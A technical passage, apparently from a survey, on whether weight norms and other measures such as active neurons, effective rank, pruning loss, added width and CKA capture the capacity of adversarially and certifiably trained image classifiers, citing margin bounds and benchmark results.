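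The first term, $\hat e_\gamma$, is the share of training images on which the true class leads by γ or less. A larger γ raises this share but lowers the next term. The norm $\|X\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel values in the training set. Dividing it by n gives the length of a typical image divided by √n, so quadrupling the number of images halves this quantity. The largest layer width, h, appears only inside a logarithm. The last term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative training sample, and the symbol Õ omits constants and further logarithms.

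The weights enter through R, the spectral complexity. For a ReLU network it is

$$R=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_\sigma\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(\frac{\|W_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|_\sigma}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}$$

where $\|W_i\|_\sigma$ is the spectral norm and $\|W_i^\top\|_{2,1}$ adds up the Euclidean lengths of the matrix's rows, one for each neuron. (The full version measures each matrix's distance from a fixed reference matrix, which is zero here.) The product of spectral norms is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant for Euclidean perturbations.

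The second factor depends on how each layer's weights are distributed across neurons and directions. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons whose incoming weight vectors all have length 1. If the vectors are orthogonal, the spectral norm is 1 and the ratio in the formula is 100. If they are identical, the spectral norm is 10 and the ratio is 10. In a layer where only one neuron has nonzero weights, the ratio is 1. Doubling a layer's weights leaves the ratio unchanged, so the scale of the weights affects only the product of spectral norms.

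Suppose a four-layer network has a spectral norm of 2 and a ratio of 5 in every layer. The product is 16, the second factor is 40, and R is 640. With 50,000 training images of Euclidean norm 30, the complexity term is about 86/γ, before any constants or logarithms. Unless most margins are well above 86, the bound on test error exceeds 100%, so Bartlett and colleagues use it to compare networks rather than to predict their error rates.

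### Dividing by the margin

If the weights in every layer of this network double, the product of spectral norms rises from 16 to 256 and R rises from 640 to 10,240. By the scaling rule derived earlier, every lead also becomes 16 times as large, so R/γ stays the same. The network looks far more complex by the raw norm, although it classifies every image as before.

A margin without a norm would be just as misleading. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) considers a bound that contains the margin γ but no norms. Such a bound cannot be valid, because enlarging the weights of a network that fits its training data could make the margins huge and bring the bound on its test error close to zero, however badly the network generalised.

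Bartlett and colleagues tested the ratio on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, without weight decay or batch normalisation. They trained it on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The product of spectral norms kept growing during training, even after the gap between training and test error had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margin removed this growth. The distribution of normalised margins also stabilised, even as the weights kept growing.

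The results with random labels give some support to the view that the norm measures capacity. A network can fit random labels only by memorising them, which presumably takes more of its capacity than learning real classes does. The raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, but after division by R they were clearly smaller for the random ones, so the harder fitting problem required a larger norm for the same margin. However, this comparison used normalised margins, and the network with the larger norm per unit of margin had learned nothing useful about new images.

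Weight decay did not visibly change the normalised margins or the test error. It has a large effect in adversarial training, but the networks in this experiment had no batch normalisation and were trained only on clean images.

### Perturbations and the number of pixels

The bound above concerns errors on clean images. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked out what changes when an attacker can move every pixel by ε. They used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a class can match random signs:

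$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal F)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big]$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose the class consists of linear functions whose weight vector has Euclidean length at most W, and the two inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best choice of weights gives a sum of √2 W for any signs, so the complexity is about 0.71W. If W doubles, so does the complexity. For robust training, the class contains worst-case margins instead of ordinary outputs.

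Let d be the number of input values, and let the limit on the weights be $\|w\|_p\le W$, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Yin and colleagues proved that the adversarial complexity $\tilde{\mathfrak R}$ satisfies

$$\max\Big\{\mathfrak R,\; c\,\frac{\varepsilon W d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Big\}\;\le\;\tilde{\mathfrak R}\;\le\;\mathfrak R+\frac{\varepsilon W d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}$$

for a constant c between 0 and 1. Robust generalisation is therefore never easier than ordinary generalisation by this measure, and the lower bound shows that the extra term is unavoidable.

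The dimension matters because an attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin. If only the Euclidean norm is limited to W, ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W√d, which happens when the weight is spread evenly over all d inputs. That is 28W for an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, and about 55W for a CIFAR-10 image. If the ℓ1 norm is limited to W instead, ‖w‖₁ is at most W for any number of pixels. In the formula, this is the case p = 1, where 1/q is zero and $d^{1/q}$ is 1. With ε = 0.1, W = 1 and 10,000 MNIST images, the extra term is 0.028 under the Euclidean limit and 0.001 under the ℓ1 limit.

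This comparison favors the ℓ1 limit, because fewer classifiers have an ℓ1 norm of at most W than a Euclidean norm of at most W. If a good classifier has to use all d pixels roughly equally, its ℓ1 norm is about √d times its Euclidean norm, so W must be about √d times as large and the advantage disappears. The ℓ1 limit helps when a good classifier needs only a few pixels.

*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis to perturbations measured in any ℓp norm. Which weight norm must be limited to avoid the extra dimension term depends on the attack. A Euclidean attack reduces a linear classifier's margin by ε times the Euclidean norm of its weights, so limiting that norm is enough. Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that, in practice, the controlled norm should match the perturbation.

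For deep networks, Yin and colleagues proved only a lower bound on the adversarial complexity. If the product of spectral norms can be as large as r, this complexity is at least a constant times

$$r\Big(\frac{\|X\|_2}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac dn}\Big)$$

Without an attacker, the corresponding upper bound depends only logarithmically on the dimension. For networks with one hidden layer, limiting the sum of the absolute values of the first-layer weights also removes the √d from a bound based on a certified loss.

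Their experiments agree with the theory, within limits. The gap between robust training and test error grew when they enlarged MNIST images from 196 to 784 and then 3,136 pixels. They halved the pixel values at each enlargement to keep each image's Euclidean length the same, so a fixed ε became twice as strong relative to the pixels. The experiment therefore illustrates the √d term but does not show that sharper images are harder to classify robustly. An ℓ1 penalty narrowed the gap, both for linear classifiers trained on 1,000 MNIST images and for a four-layer network trained on the full set. However, a narrower gap does not always mean better test accuracy, as Ghiasi and colleagues found when they made weight decay too strong.

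### Permitted complexity and used complexity

Rademacher complexity is defined for a class of functions. It is zero for a class with only one function, however large that function's weights are, because the random signs average out. The norms enter the bound because it has to cover every function with norms up to a given size that training could have chosen. The bound therefore limits how complex a network with norms of that size could be, the second of the three senses of capacity set out at the start. It does not measure how much of that complexity the trained network uses, which is none for Liang and Huang's constant network.

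The theory allows for over-regularisation. A tight limit on the norms can prevent a network from reaching a lead of γ on many training images, which raises the first term of the margin bound. For instance, suppose two images from different classes are a distance of 1 apart and the product of spectral norms is 2. The difference between two class scores can then change by at most 2√2 between the images, so the true class cannot lead by more than about 1.41 on both. A network can still classify both images correctly, even with a much smaller product.

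If two networks have equal margins on the training images, the one with the larger R has the worse bound. A large norm therefore counts against a network here, although it can also be read as a merit. Judging Zhang and colleagues' networks this way would require the norms of all the layers and the margins on the training images. Their choice of norm has a precedent, because Bartlett and colleagues trace norm-based bounds for networks to a 1996 analysis that can be stated in terms of the ℓ∞ induced norm. Those bounds also divide by the margin.

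### Regression, where the norm sets the adversarial risk

In linear regression, the norm has a much more direct meaning. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied a model with estimated weights $\hat\theta$ and an attacker who can move the input by a Euclidean distance of at most α. Such an attack can shift the prediction by exactly $\alpha\|\hat\theta\|_2$. If S is the average squared error in predicting the true function on clean inputs, the average squared error under attack, A, lies between two multiples of the same sum:

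$$S+\alpha^2\,\mathbb E\|\hat\theta\|_2^2\;\le\;A\;\le\;2\big(S+\alpha^2\,\mathbb E\|\hat\theta\|_2^2\big)$$

Suppose a prediction is off by 0.1, the weights have length 2 and α is 0.5. Multiplying α by this norm gives 1, so the attack can raise the error to 1.1 and the squared error from 0.01 to 1.21.

Hao and Zhang applied this to benign overfitting, in which a model with very many weights fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new data well. They studied the smallest-norm solution that fits the data. Provided the noise is not too small, its clean error tends to zero as the training set grows, while its error under attack tends to infinity for any fixed α. The model stores the noise in many directions that barely affect its predictions on new inputs, but an attacker can push an input along them. Without noise, the solution is a projection of the true weights and its norm cannot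 exceed theirs, so any excess norm comes from fitting the noise.

Under additional conditions on the data, no penalty on the squared norm, however strong or weak, keeps both the clean error and the error under attack small. Hao and Zhang obtained similar results for two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where training changes the weights so little that the network behaves much like a linear model.

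The norm is this informative because the targets fix the output's scale, as in Ma and colleagues' regression, and because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. Neither condition holds for a deep classifier, so only measurements can show whether its norms predict robustness.

### Norm measures across 1,344 networks

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) ran the largest such test under adversarial training. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, combining three residual architectures with ordinary training, PGD training, TRADES and a related method called MART. They also varied the number of attack steps, the batch size, data augmentation, extra data, early stopping and an optimisation method that perturbs the weights. They kept weight decay at 0.0005 throughout, so the study did not test a stronger penalty.

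For each network they computed the robust generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training images minus accuracy on the test images, both under a ten-step PGD attack. The gap ranged from 0 to about 70 percentage points. They compared it with several norm measures, after merging each batch normalisation layer into a neighbouring convolution so that the norms described the effective weights.

One of these measures is the product of the layers' spectral norms, and another is the product of their Frobenius norms. A third is the Euclidean distance of the weights from their starting values, averaged over layers. The path norm is found by squaring every weight, feeding in an image of ones and adding up the outputs. Large weights don't add to it if no nonzero weights connect them to the output, so Liang and Huang's constant network has a path norm of zero.

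The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, τ, for these measures and for the average lead on attacked training images, measured in predicted probabilities. τ is 1 if the network with the higher measure has the larger gap in every pair, 0 if it does in half of the pairs, and −1 if it does in none. "Well fitted" networks have a cross-entropy of at most 1.5 on attacked training images. The last three columns are averages over comparisons within one architecture.

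| Measure | Gap, all networks | Gap, same architecture | Gap, same architecture, well fitted | Robust test accuracy, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Distance from start | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Lead on attacked training images | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

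Comparing norms across architectures is nearly pointless. The logarithm of the squared Frobenius product was roughly 50 to 100 for the smallest architecture and 140 to 200 for a deeper one, regardless of how robust the networks were. Within an architecture, larger Frobenius products and path norms went with larger gaps, as the theory predicts. The product of spectral norms, the main factor in Bartlett and colleagues' bound, was almost useless for predicting the gap.

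These results do not test that bound directly, because Kim and colleagues did not divide the norms by the margin. The strong positive correlation between the lead and the gap does not clearly contradict the theory, in which larger margins reduce the permitted gap, because the lead is not normalised either. Scaling up the weights of a network that already fits its training images pushes the lead towards 1. Part of the correlation also follows from how the gap is calculated, since a network can have a large gap only if it withstands attacks on many training images.

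The same explanation partly accounts for the path norm's success. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks with nearly equal cross-entropy on attacked training images, τ was 0.25 for the path norm and about 0.1 for the two products. In a linear regression on the well-fitted networks, cross-entropy and a weight norm together explained 87% or 88% of the variance in the gap. Cross-entropy and the least useful of the other measures explained 86%, so the norms added very little to what the training loss already explained.

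The last column, robust test accuracy, matters more than the gap for the claim that large norms are a merit. The Frobenius product had a weak positive correlation with robust test accuracy (0.22). The relationship was stronger in pairs of networks that differed only in whether training used one attack step or ten, where the network with the larger product was more robust in about four pairs out of five. This is some of the best evidence that larger norms can accompany better robust training, but it is still a correlation, because changing the attack changed both the norm and the robustness. The network with the larger product also had the larger gap in about four pairs out of five.

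The pattern was less stable in public models. Among the CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, comparisons within one architecture gave an average τ of 0.24 for the path norm (standard deviation 0.26) and 0.12 for the Frobenius product (standard deviation 0.40). On CIFAR-100, the path norm had a higher τ of 0.55. Kim and colleagues could not control for differences in the models' activation functions and training data.

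Studies of ordinary training had found similar instability. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and found that none predicted the direction of a change in generalisation across all the training conditions, as opposed to on average. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) adds that a measure that captures the cause of good generalisation should not change much under modest changes to the optimiser, the hyperparameters or the stopping rule, because these usually have little effect on how well a network generalises. Raw weight norms have trouble meeting this requirement because they can keep growing after a network's predictions have settled, and under batch normalisation they depend on the learning rate.

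## More direct measures of how much capacity is used

Researchers can study how much capacity a network uses without measuring the size of its weights. They can count the neurons that respond to an image, estimate how many independent directions a layer uses, delete weights and see how far accuracy falls, or add neurons and see whether accuracy rises.

Ideally, a measure of how much capacity is used would change only when the network's function does. Layer rescaling, the tenfold shift of scale between adjacent layers described earlier, does not change a ReLU network's function. Neither does neuron rescaling, which multiplies one neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10. Both can change a layer's norm, and neuron rescaling also changes some of the more direct measures.

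### Counting active neurons

The share of active neurons is the percentage of ReLUs with an output above zero on a clean image, averaged over many images. Neither kind of rescaling affects it, because a positive factor cannot change the sign of a neuron's input.

Like the counts of inactive neurons after IBP training, the average number of active neurons does not show whether the same neurons are active on every image. If the active neurons are always the same 400 of 1,000, the network acts as a linear function on these images. The average also counts both neurons when two compute the same thing.

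For CTBENCH, their benchmark of certified training, Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods under equal conditions and then counted active neurons. The equal conditions matter because low accuracy is often the main evidence that a method wastes capacity, and poor tuning can also lower accuracy.

### Retuning the methods

Earlier papers often compared a new method with published numbers from different training schedules and verifiers. CTBENCH uses the same seven-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation for every method. The verifier first tries fast bounds, then runs for up to 1,000 seconds on each image that those bounds fail to certify. Mao and colleagues also corrected a common error in implementations of batch normalisation. Some earlier code updated the statistics more than once within a training step, so the clean loss and the robust loss applied to slightly different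 networks.

They then tuned each method's own settings and increased the ℓ1 penalty until training and validation accuracy roughly matched. The table compares their certified accuracies with those from the literature, in per cent. TAPS applies IBP to the first part of the network and an attack to the rest, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small boxes.

| Method | MNIST 0.3, earlier | Retuned | CIFAR-10 2/255, earlier | Retuned | CIFAR-10 8/255, earlier | Retuned |
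|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 93.10 | 93.80 | 52.85 | 55.99 | 34.97 | 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 92.98 | 93.90 | 53.97 | 57.11 | 33.38 | 32.59 |
| SABR | 93.40 | 93.68 | 62.84 | 63.61 | 35.13 | 35.34 |
| TAPS | 93.62 | 93.95 | 61.56 | 61.27 | 35.10 | 35.25 |
| STAPS | 93.51 | 93.64 | 62.98 | 64.21 | 34.65 | 35.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 93.62 | 93.90 | 63.24 | 64.41 | 35.44 | 35.41 |

At the two larger radii, the best newer method's lead over IBP shrank from about half a point on both data sets to 0.15 points on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10, both within the variation between random seeds. At 2/255, IBP still trails by more than eight points, so tuning does not explain its deficit there.

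For IBP on MNIST, the new code gave 93.18% with the old settings and 93.80% with the tuned ones. Most of that gain seems to come from the settings, although Mao and colleagues warn that the effects of tuning and the code cannot be fully separated.

CTBENCH also tested an ℓ1 penalty at the large radii for which Zhang and colleagues had reported no result. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best of three strengths raised IBP's certified accuracy from 93.56% to 93.82%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the only strength reported lowered it from 35.28% to 34.36%, and tuning selected no penalty for any of the six certified methods. This would be expected if smaller weights reduce useful capacity when the images are hard and the radius is large. The CIFAR-10 drop is about three times the standard deviation between seeds, but it comes from a single pair of runs.

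### Neuron use in the retuned networks

After ordinary training, 42.99% of the neurons were active on MNIST and 35.79% on CIFAR-10. Keeping more neurons active does not seem to be an advantage in itself. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP did, but they had higher clean accuracy (99.16% and 99.18%, compared with 98.87%) and slightly higher certified accuracy.

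At ε = 0.3, TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more neurons active than at 0.1, while IBP did not. EDAC, an improved form of adversarial training, behaved like TAPS and MTL-IBP, and it withstood more attacks than ordinary PGD training. Mao and colleagues suggest that the ability to keep more neurons active when the task requires them is what matters. The accuracies support this only modestly. Averaged over three seeds, MTL-IBP and IBP both certified 93.82% of the images at ε = 0.3, although MTL-IBP was 0.2 percentage points more accurate on clean images.

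On CIFAR-10, adversarial training activated more neurons at the larger radius, but none of the certified methods did. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that certified training still leaves capacity unused at large radii. They also note that neuron use follows no consistent pattern across data sets, so ranking methods by it would be risky.

A related measure is the share of unstable neurons, which are active for some permitted changes to an image and inactive for others. Mao and colleagues estimated a lower bound by adding random noise to each image 50 times and an upper bound with IBP. In CIFAR-10 networks trained for changes of up to 2/255, the share was between 0.97% and 1.26% after IBP training and between 1.53% and 3.42% after MTL-IBP training. Both networks are therefore almost linear around each image, though they may still be highly nonlinear between images.

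### Regularisation strength

CTBENCH measures how strongly each method constrains the network using propagation tightness, the width of the true output box divided by the width of the IBP box. On MNIST at ε = 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy fell consistently as tightness rose, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. At the larger radii, all the methods produced much tighter networks and this relationship no longer held. Networks with similar tightness differed widely in certified accuracy, and the least tight network was not always the best.

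A network with very loose IBP bounds can still have high certified accuracy if the verifier is good enough. At 2/255, IBP bounds certified 54.22% of the images for the IBP-trained network and only 0.62% for the MTL-IBP network. The full verifier certified 55.99% and 64.41%, respectively.

As in the earlier test of SABR's box size, Mao and colleagues varied one setting within each method, gradually weakening the IBP part of SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP at 2/255. Clean and certified accuracy both rose at first, as expected if the stronger constraint had over-regularised the network. Beyond a certain point, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell steeply. The network then had enough freedom to fit the images, but the verifier could prove fewer of its answers. Tightness therefore measures how constrained the network is, and a lightly constrained network may still leave much of its capacity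 unused.

### Effective rank

The rank of a matrix counts a tiny direction as fully as a large one. The effective rank gives small directions less weight. If $s_1,\dots,s_k$ are the singular values of a matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches its principal directions, then

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

The effective rank equals k if all k singular values are equal, and it is close to 1 if one is much larger than the rest. The matrix with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1) has singular values of 2.83 and 1.41, so its effective rank is 1.89. The matrix with rows (2, 2) and (1, 1) has an effective rank of 1, and the one with rows (3, 0) and (0, 3) has an effective rank of 2. The same formula works for activations, using a matrix with one row per image and one column per neuron.

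Layer rescaling multiplies all the singular values by the same number, so it doesn't change the effective rank, but neuron rescaling can. Multiplying the first row of the tripling matrix by 10 gives the rows (30, 0) and (0, 3), and the effective rank falls from 2 to 1.36 even though the next layer cancels the change. Comparing two networks by this measure therefore requires putting their neurons on a common scale, for example by dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation.

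The effective rank of the weights also counts directions that no image activates and, like filter diversity, can be high even before training. The effective rank of the activations leaves out those unused directions, but a high value may still reflect noise. *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which penalties that favour low-dimensional activations made networks more robust. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a robust network should use as many directions as it can. Gavrikov and Keuper found more diverse filters in robust networks, but diverse weights can still produce activations that vary in only a few directions.

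### Accuracy lost under pruning

Pruning deletes some of the weights and usually trains the remaining ones a little further. If accuracy barely falls, the network can do the task without the deleted weights.

In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) pruned VGG-16, a convolutional network, after adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. HYDRA learns an importance score for each weight by minimising the adversarial loss of the pruned network, then deletes the weights with the lowest scores, whereas the usual rule deletes the smallest weights. Before pruning, the network correctly classified 82.7% of clean images and 51.9% of attacked ones. The table shows both accuracies after pruning, in per cent, and those of equally sparse networks trained from scratch.

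| Weights deleted | HYDRA: clean | Attacked | Smallest first: clean | Attacked | From scratch: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.5 | 49.5 | 78.8 | 47.7 | 74.7 | 45.6 |
| 95% | 78.9 | 48.7 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 71.5 | 42.3 |
| 99% | 73.2 | 41.7 | 63.2 | 34.1 | 34.4 | 24.6 |

The network lost only 3.2 points of robust accuracy when HYDRA pruned 95% of its weights. At 99%, it lost about a fifth of its robust accuracy and a ninth of its clean accuracy, so robustness seems to depend on more of the connections than clean accuracy does.

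The result depends heavily on the pruning rule. At 99% pruning, deleting the smallest weights reduced robust accuracy by almost eight points more than HYDRA did, and a better rule than HYDRA might reduce it even less. Pruning can show that a network does not need certain weights, but a large drop in accuracy does not prove that it needed all the weights removed.

Weights that can be removed from a trained network may still have been needed to train it. At 99% sparsity, the network trained from scratch correctly classified only 24.6% of the images under attack, compared with 41.7% for the network that HYDRA pruned after training. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 26 pruning methods for robust networks, likewise notes that most parameters help training find a good solution and become superfluous afterwards.

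How much a network loses also depends on how it was trained. The results in the table come from a method that adds unlabelled images to CIFAR-10. Sehwag and colleagues also pruned a VGG-16 network trained with Madry and colleagues' standard method. Its robust accuracy was 44.2% before pruning, 45.1% after 90% of the weights were removed and 44.7% after 95% were removed. The network may have used some of its connections to memorise training images, so deleting them did no harm. When 99% of the weights were removed, robust accuracy fell to 37.9%. *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021) describes an earlier study in which robustness also fell as compression increased.

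The size of an individual weight is some indication of its importance. HYDRA sets the initial scores in proportion to the weights, after dividing each layer by its largest weight. With random initial scores, robust accuracy at 90% sparsity was about 45% instead of 49.5%. However, this applies to weights within the same layer and does not make a layer's norm a measure of the layer's usefulness.

Sehwag and colleagues also searched for robust subnetworks by deleting weights without further training. They found subnetworks with verified accuracy close to the best then published inside adversarially trained networks that had no verifiable robustness. Deleting weights cannot increase a matrix's Frobenius or ℓ∞ induced norm, so verified accuracy improved greatly with fewer connections and no increase in these norms.

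Whether rescaling affects pruning depends on how the pruning rule compares weights. Suppose two adjacent layers have 1,000 weights each, all with absolute values between 0.5 and 1.5. If layer rescaling multiplies the first layer's weights by 10 and divides the second's by 10, a rule that deletes the smallest half of all the weights would remove the entire second layer. A rule that ranks the weights within each layer avoids this problem but remains sensitive to neuron rescaling. Of the 26 methods that Piras and colleagues list, 15 choose weights across the whole network and nine choose them layer by layer.

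### The gain from added width

Besides pruning a trained network to make it smaller, researchers can train larger networks with more neurons per layer. If this improves robust accuracy, the smaller architecture was limiting it. This test compares accuracies, so rescaling the trained weights doesn't affect it.

Madry and colleagues (2018) made the original case for larger networks by training networks of different sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and finding that larger ones were more accurate and more robust. They reasoned that a robust classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary because it must classify every permitted version of an image correctly. This argument concerns the capacity of the architecture and implies nothing about the size of its weights. Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, repeated the comparison with 26 small networks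 but without adversarial training. Performance generally rose with the number of parameters, then levelled off.

The benefit of width also depends on how strongly training penalises sensitivity to perturbations. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, studied this with a loss of the form

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta,y)-L(x,y)\Big]$$

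where λ sets the strength of the penalty. TRADES uses a closely related penalty. They also split robust accuracy into two parts. An image is stable if no attack changes the network's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong, and it is robust if it is both stable and correctly classified. The table shows their results for TRADES on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 34-layer networks of three widths. The first three rows use the standard λ of 6, and the last three use the best λ for each width.

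| Width | λ | Clean (%) | Stable (%) | Robust under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78 | 71.92 | 48.01 |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59 | 72.00 | 55.61 |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21 | 72.04 | 56.43 |

Increasing the width from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by more than six points with either choice of λ, so the narrow network was short of capacity. With λ fixed at 6, increasing the width from 5 to 10 did not improve robust accuracy. Clean accuracy rose slightly, but stability fell. A larger λ raised the widest network's robust accuracy by 2.25 points, making it the most robust of the three, so the earlier penalty had been too weak for the network to use its extra capacity for robustness. At the best λ, all three networks were stable on about 72% of the images, so the remaining differences in robustness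 came from how many images they classified correctly.

Wu and colleagues attribute the loss of stability to steeper functions. They proved an upper bound on the loss gradient that grows with the square root of the width, for networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. An upper bound alone cannot establish that wider networks are steeper, but they also generally measured larger local Lipschitz constants in wider networks during training.

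Where a network has its capacity can matter more than how much it has in total. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) varied the depth of the three stages of WRN-34-10, a wide residual network that normally has five blocks in each stage. After adversarial training, the standard version ranked 45th among 125 variants. The best variant had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages. With 22 million parameters, it withstood PGD attacks on 54.03% of the images, compared with 51.43% for the standard version, which has 46 million parameters.

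Narrowing the last stage had a similar effect. Reducing its width factor from 10 to 4 raised robust accuracy from 52.04% to 54.28%, while large reductions in the first two stages lowered it. But removing the last stage altogether left the network about two points less robust than the standard version.

Huang and colleagues then scaled the improved shape up and down. Its robust accuracy was 50.90% with 1 million parameters, 54.07% with 4 million, 54.99% with 17 million, and 55.35% with 68 million. The smallest network was clearly too small, but quadrupling the size from 17 to 68 million parameters added only 0.36 points, less than the 0.6-point difference between the standard network's own scores in the depth and width experiments. Above a few million parameters, total capacity was no longer the main limit on robust accuracy for this kind of network.

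They attribute the benefit of a smaller last stage to lower steepness, because the cuts lowered the measured local Lipschitz constant and made more images stable. Their theoretical bound assumes random weights with standard deviation σ. A layer with $h_{j-1}$ inputs and $h_j$ outputs then contributes a factor of $(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j})\,\sigma$. Increasing both sizes from 100 to 400 doubles this factor, even though the typical weight stays the same. A layer may therefore have a larger spectral norm only because it has more neurons.

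Overfitting could also be part of the explanation. Cianfarani and colleagues found that early layers settle within a few epochs of adversarial training, while deeper layers keep changing, especially when the network begins to overfit. Their width-10 network correctly classified 98.2% of the training images under attack but only 44.2% of the test images, so it had ample capacity to fit the training set.

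However, late overfitting cannot explain all of Huang and colleagues' result. They compared the improved shape with a standard one of about the same total size, using the best checkpoint of each. Robust accuracy under PGD was 55.35% for the improved shape and 53.09% for the standard one. The advantage was smaller under AutoAttack (50.03% against 49.18%).

In certified training, a larger network also solves only some of the difficult cases. With IBP training on MNIST at ε = 0.3, Mao and colleagues could not certify 771 of the 10,000 test images for a five-layer network and 620 for a seven-layer one. The two networks shared 526 of these failures, while about 48 would be expected if the failures were independent. The larger network certified about a third of the images that the smaller one could not, so capacity was only part of the problem.

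Width experiments can mislead if researchers change only the width. The lack of a gain at λ = 6 looked like a limit on what width could do, but a stronger penalty removed part of that limit. A gain from width shows only that the smaller architecture was a constraint, not how much of the larger one the trained network uses.

### Similarity between layers

If two layers represent the images in almost the same way, one of them may be adding little. Cianfarani and colleagues measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For two layers whose activations on the same images form the matrices X and Y, with each neuron's mean subtracted,

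$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Suppose each layer has one neuron, and the first layer's centred outputs on three images are (1, 0, −1). The CKA is 1 if the second layer's centred outputs are (2, 0, −2), and 0 if they are (1, −2, 1). Doubling all of a layer's activations does not change the CKA, but neuron rescaling can, because it gives one neuron more weight than the others.

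In ordinary networks, neighbouring layers form blocks, and the layers within a block resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Adversarial training largely removed these blocks and made distant layers much more alike. Using a larger training radius or a narrower network strengthened this effect. Cianfarani and colleagues conclude that a larger radius reduces a network's capacity relative to its task. However, making the robust networks ten times as wide changed the pattern very little, which is hard to explain if a shortage of capacity was the main cause.

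High similarity is also hard to interpret, because it could mean either that many layers are redundant and the network is deeper than it needs to be, or that the task uses the whole network and leaves no room for layers to specialise. Cianfarani and colleagues suggest the second possibility as a topic for future work. CKA can also miss small but important differences. Earlier research found that removing components important for accuracy may barely change the CKA score.

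### Comparing the measures

The table compares these measures with the weight norm. The last column covers evidence that a measure predicts robust or certified accuracy, which is separate from whether it describes how much capacity is used.

| Measure | What it measures | Effect of rescaling | Evidence that it predicts robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Size of a layer's weights | Layer and neuron rescaling can both change it | Weak: in Kim and colleagues' study, a rank correlation of 0.22 for the product of Frobenius norms within one architecture |
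| Share of active neurons | Neurons that respond to a typical image | None | Inconsistent: on MNIST at ε = 0.1, some better certified networks had fewer active neurons |
| Effective rank | Number of directions that carry substantial weight or activation | Neuron rescaling changes it | Indirect: penalties favouring low-dimensional activations have improved robustness |
| Accuracy lost under pruning | Connections the trained network can do without | Depends on how the rule compares weights | Limited: the loss varies with the pruning rule and the training method |
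| Gain from added width | Whether the smaller architecture limits accuracy | None | Direct for the networks compared: large for narrow networks, small for wide ones |
| Propagation tightness | How closely IBP bounds match the true output range | None | Strong at small radii, where tighter networks have lower certified accuracy; unclear at large radii |
| CKA between layers | How similarly two layers represent the images | Neuron rescaling can change it | Weak: a tenfold increase in width hardly changes it |
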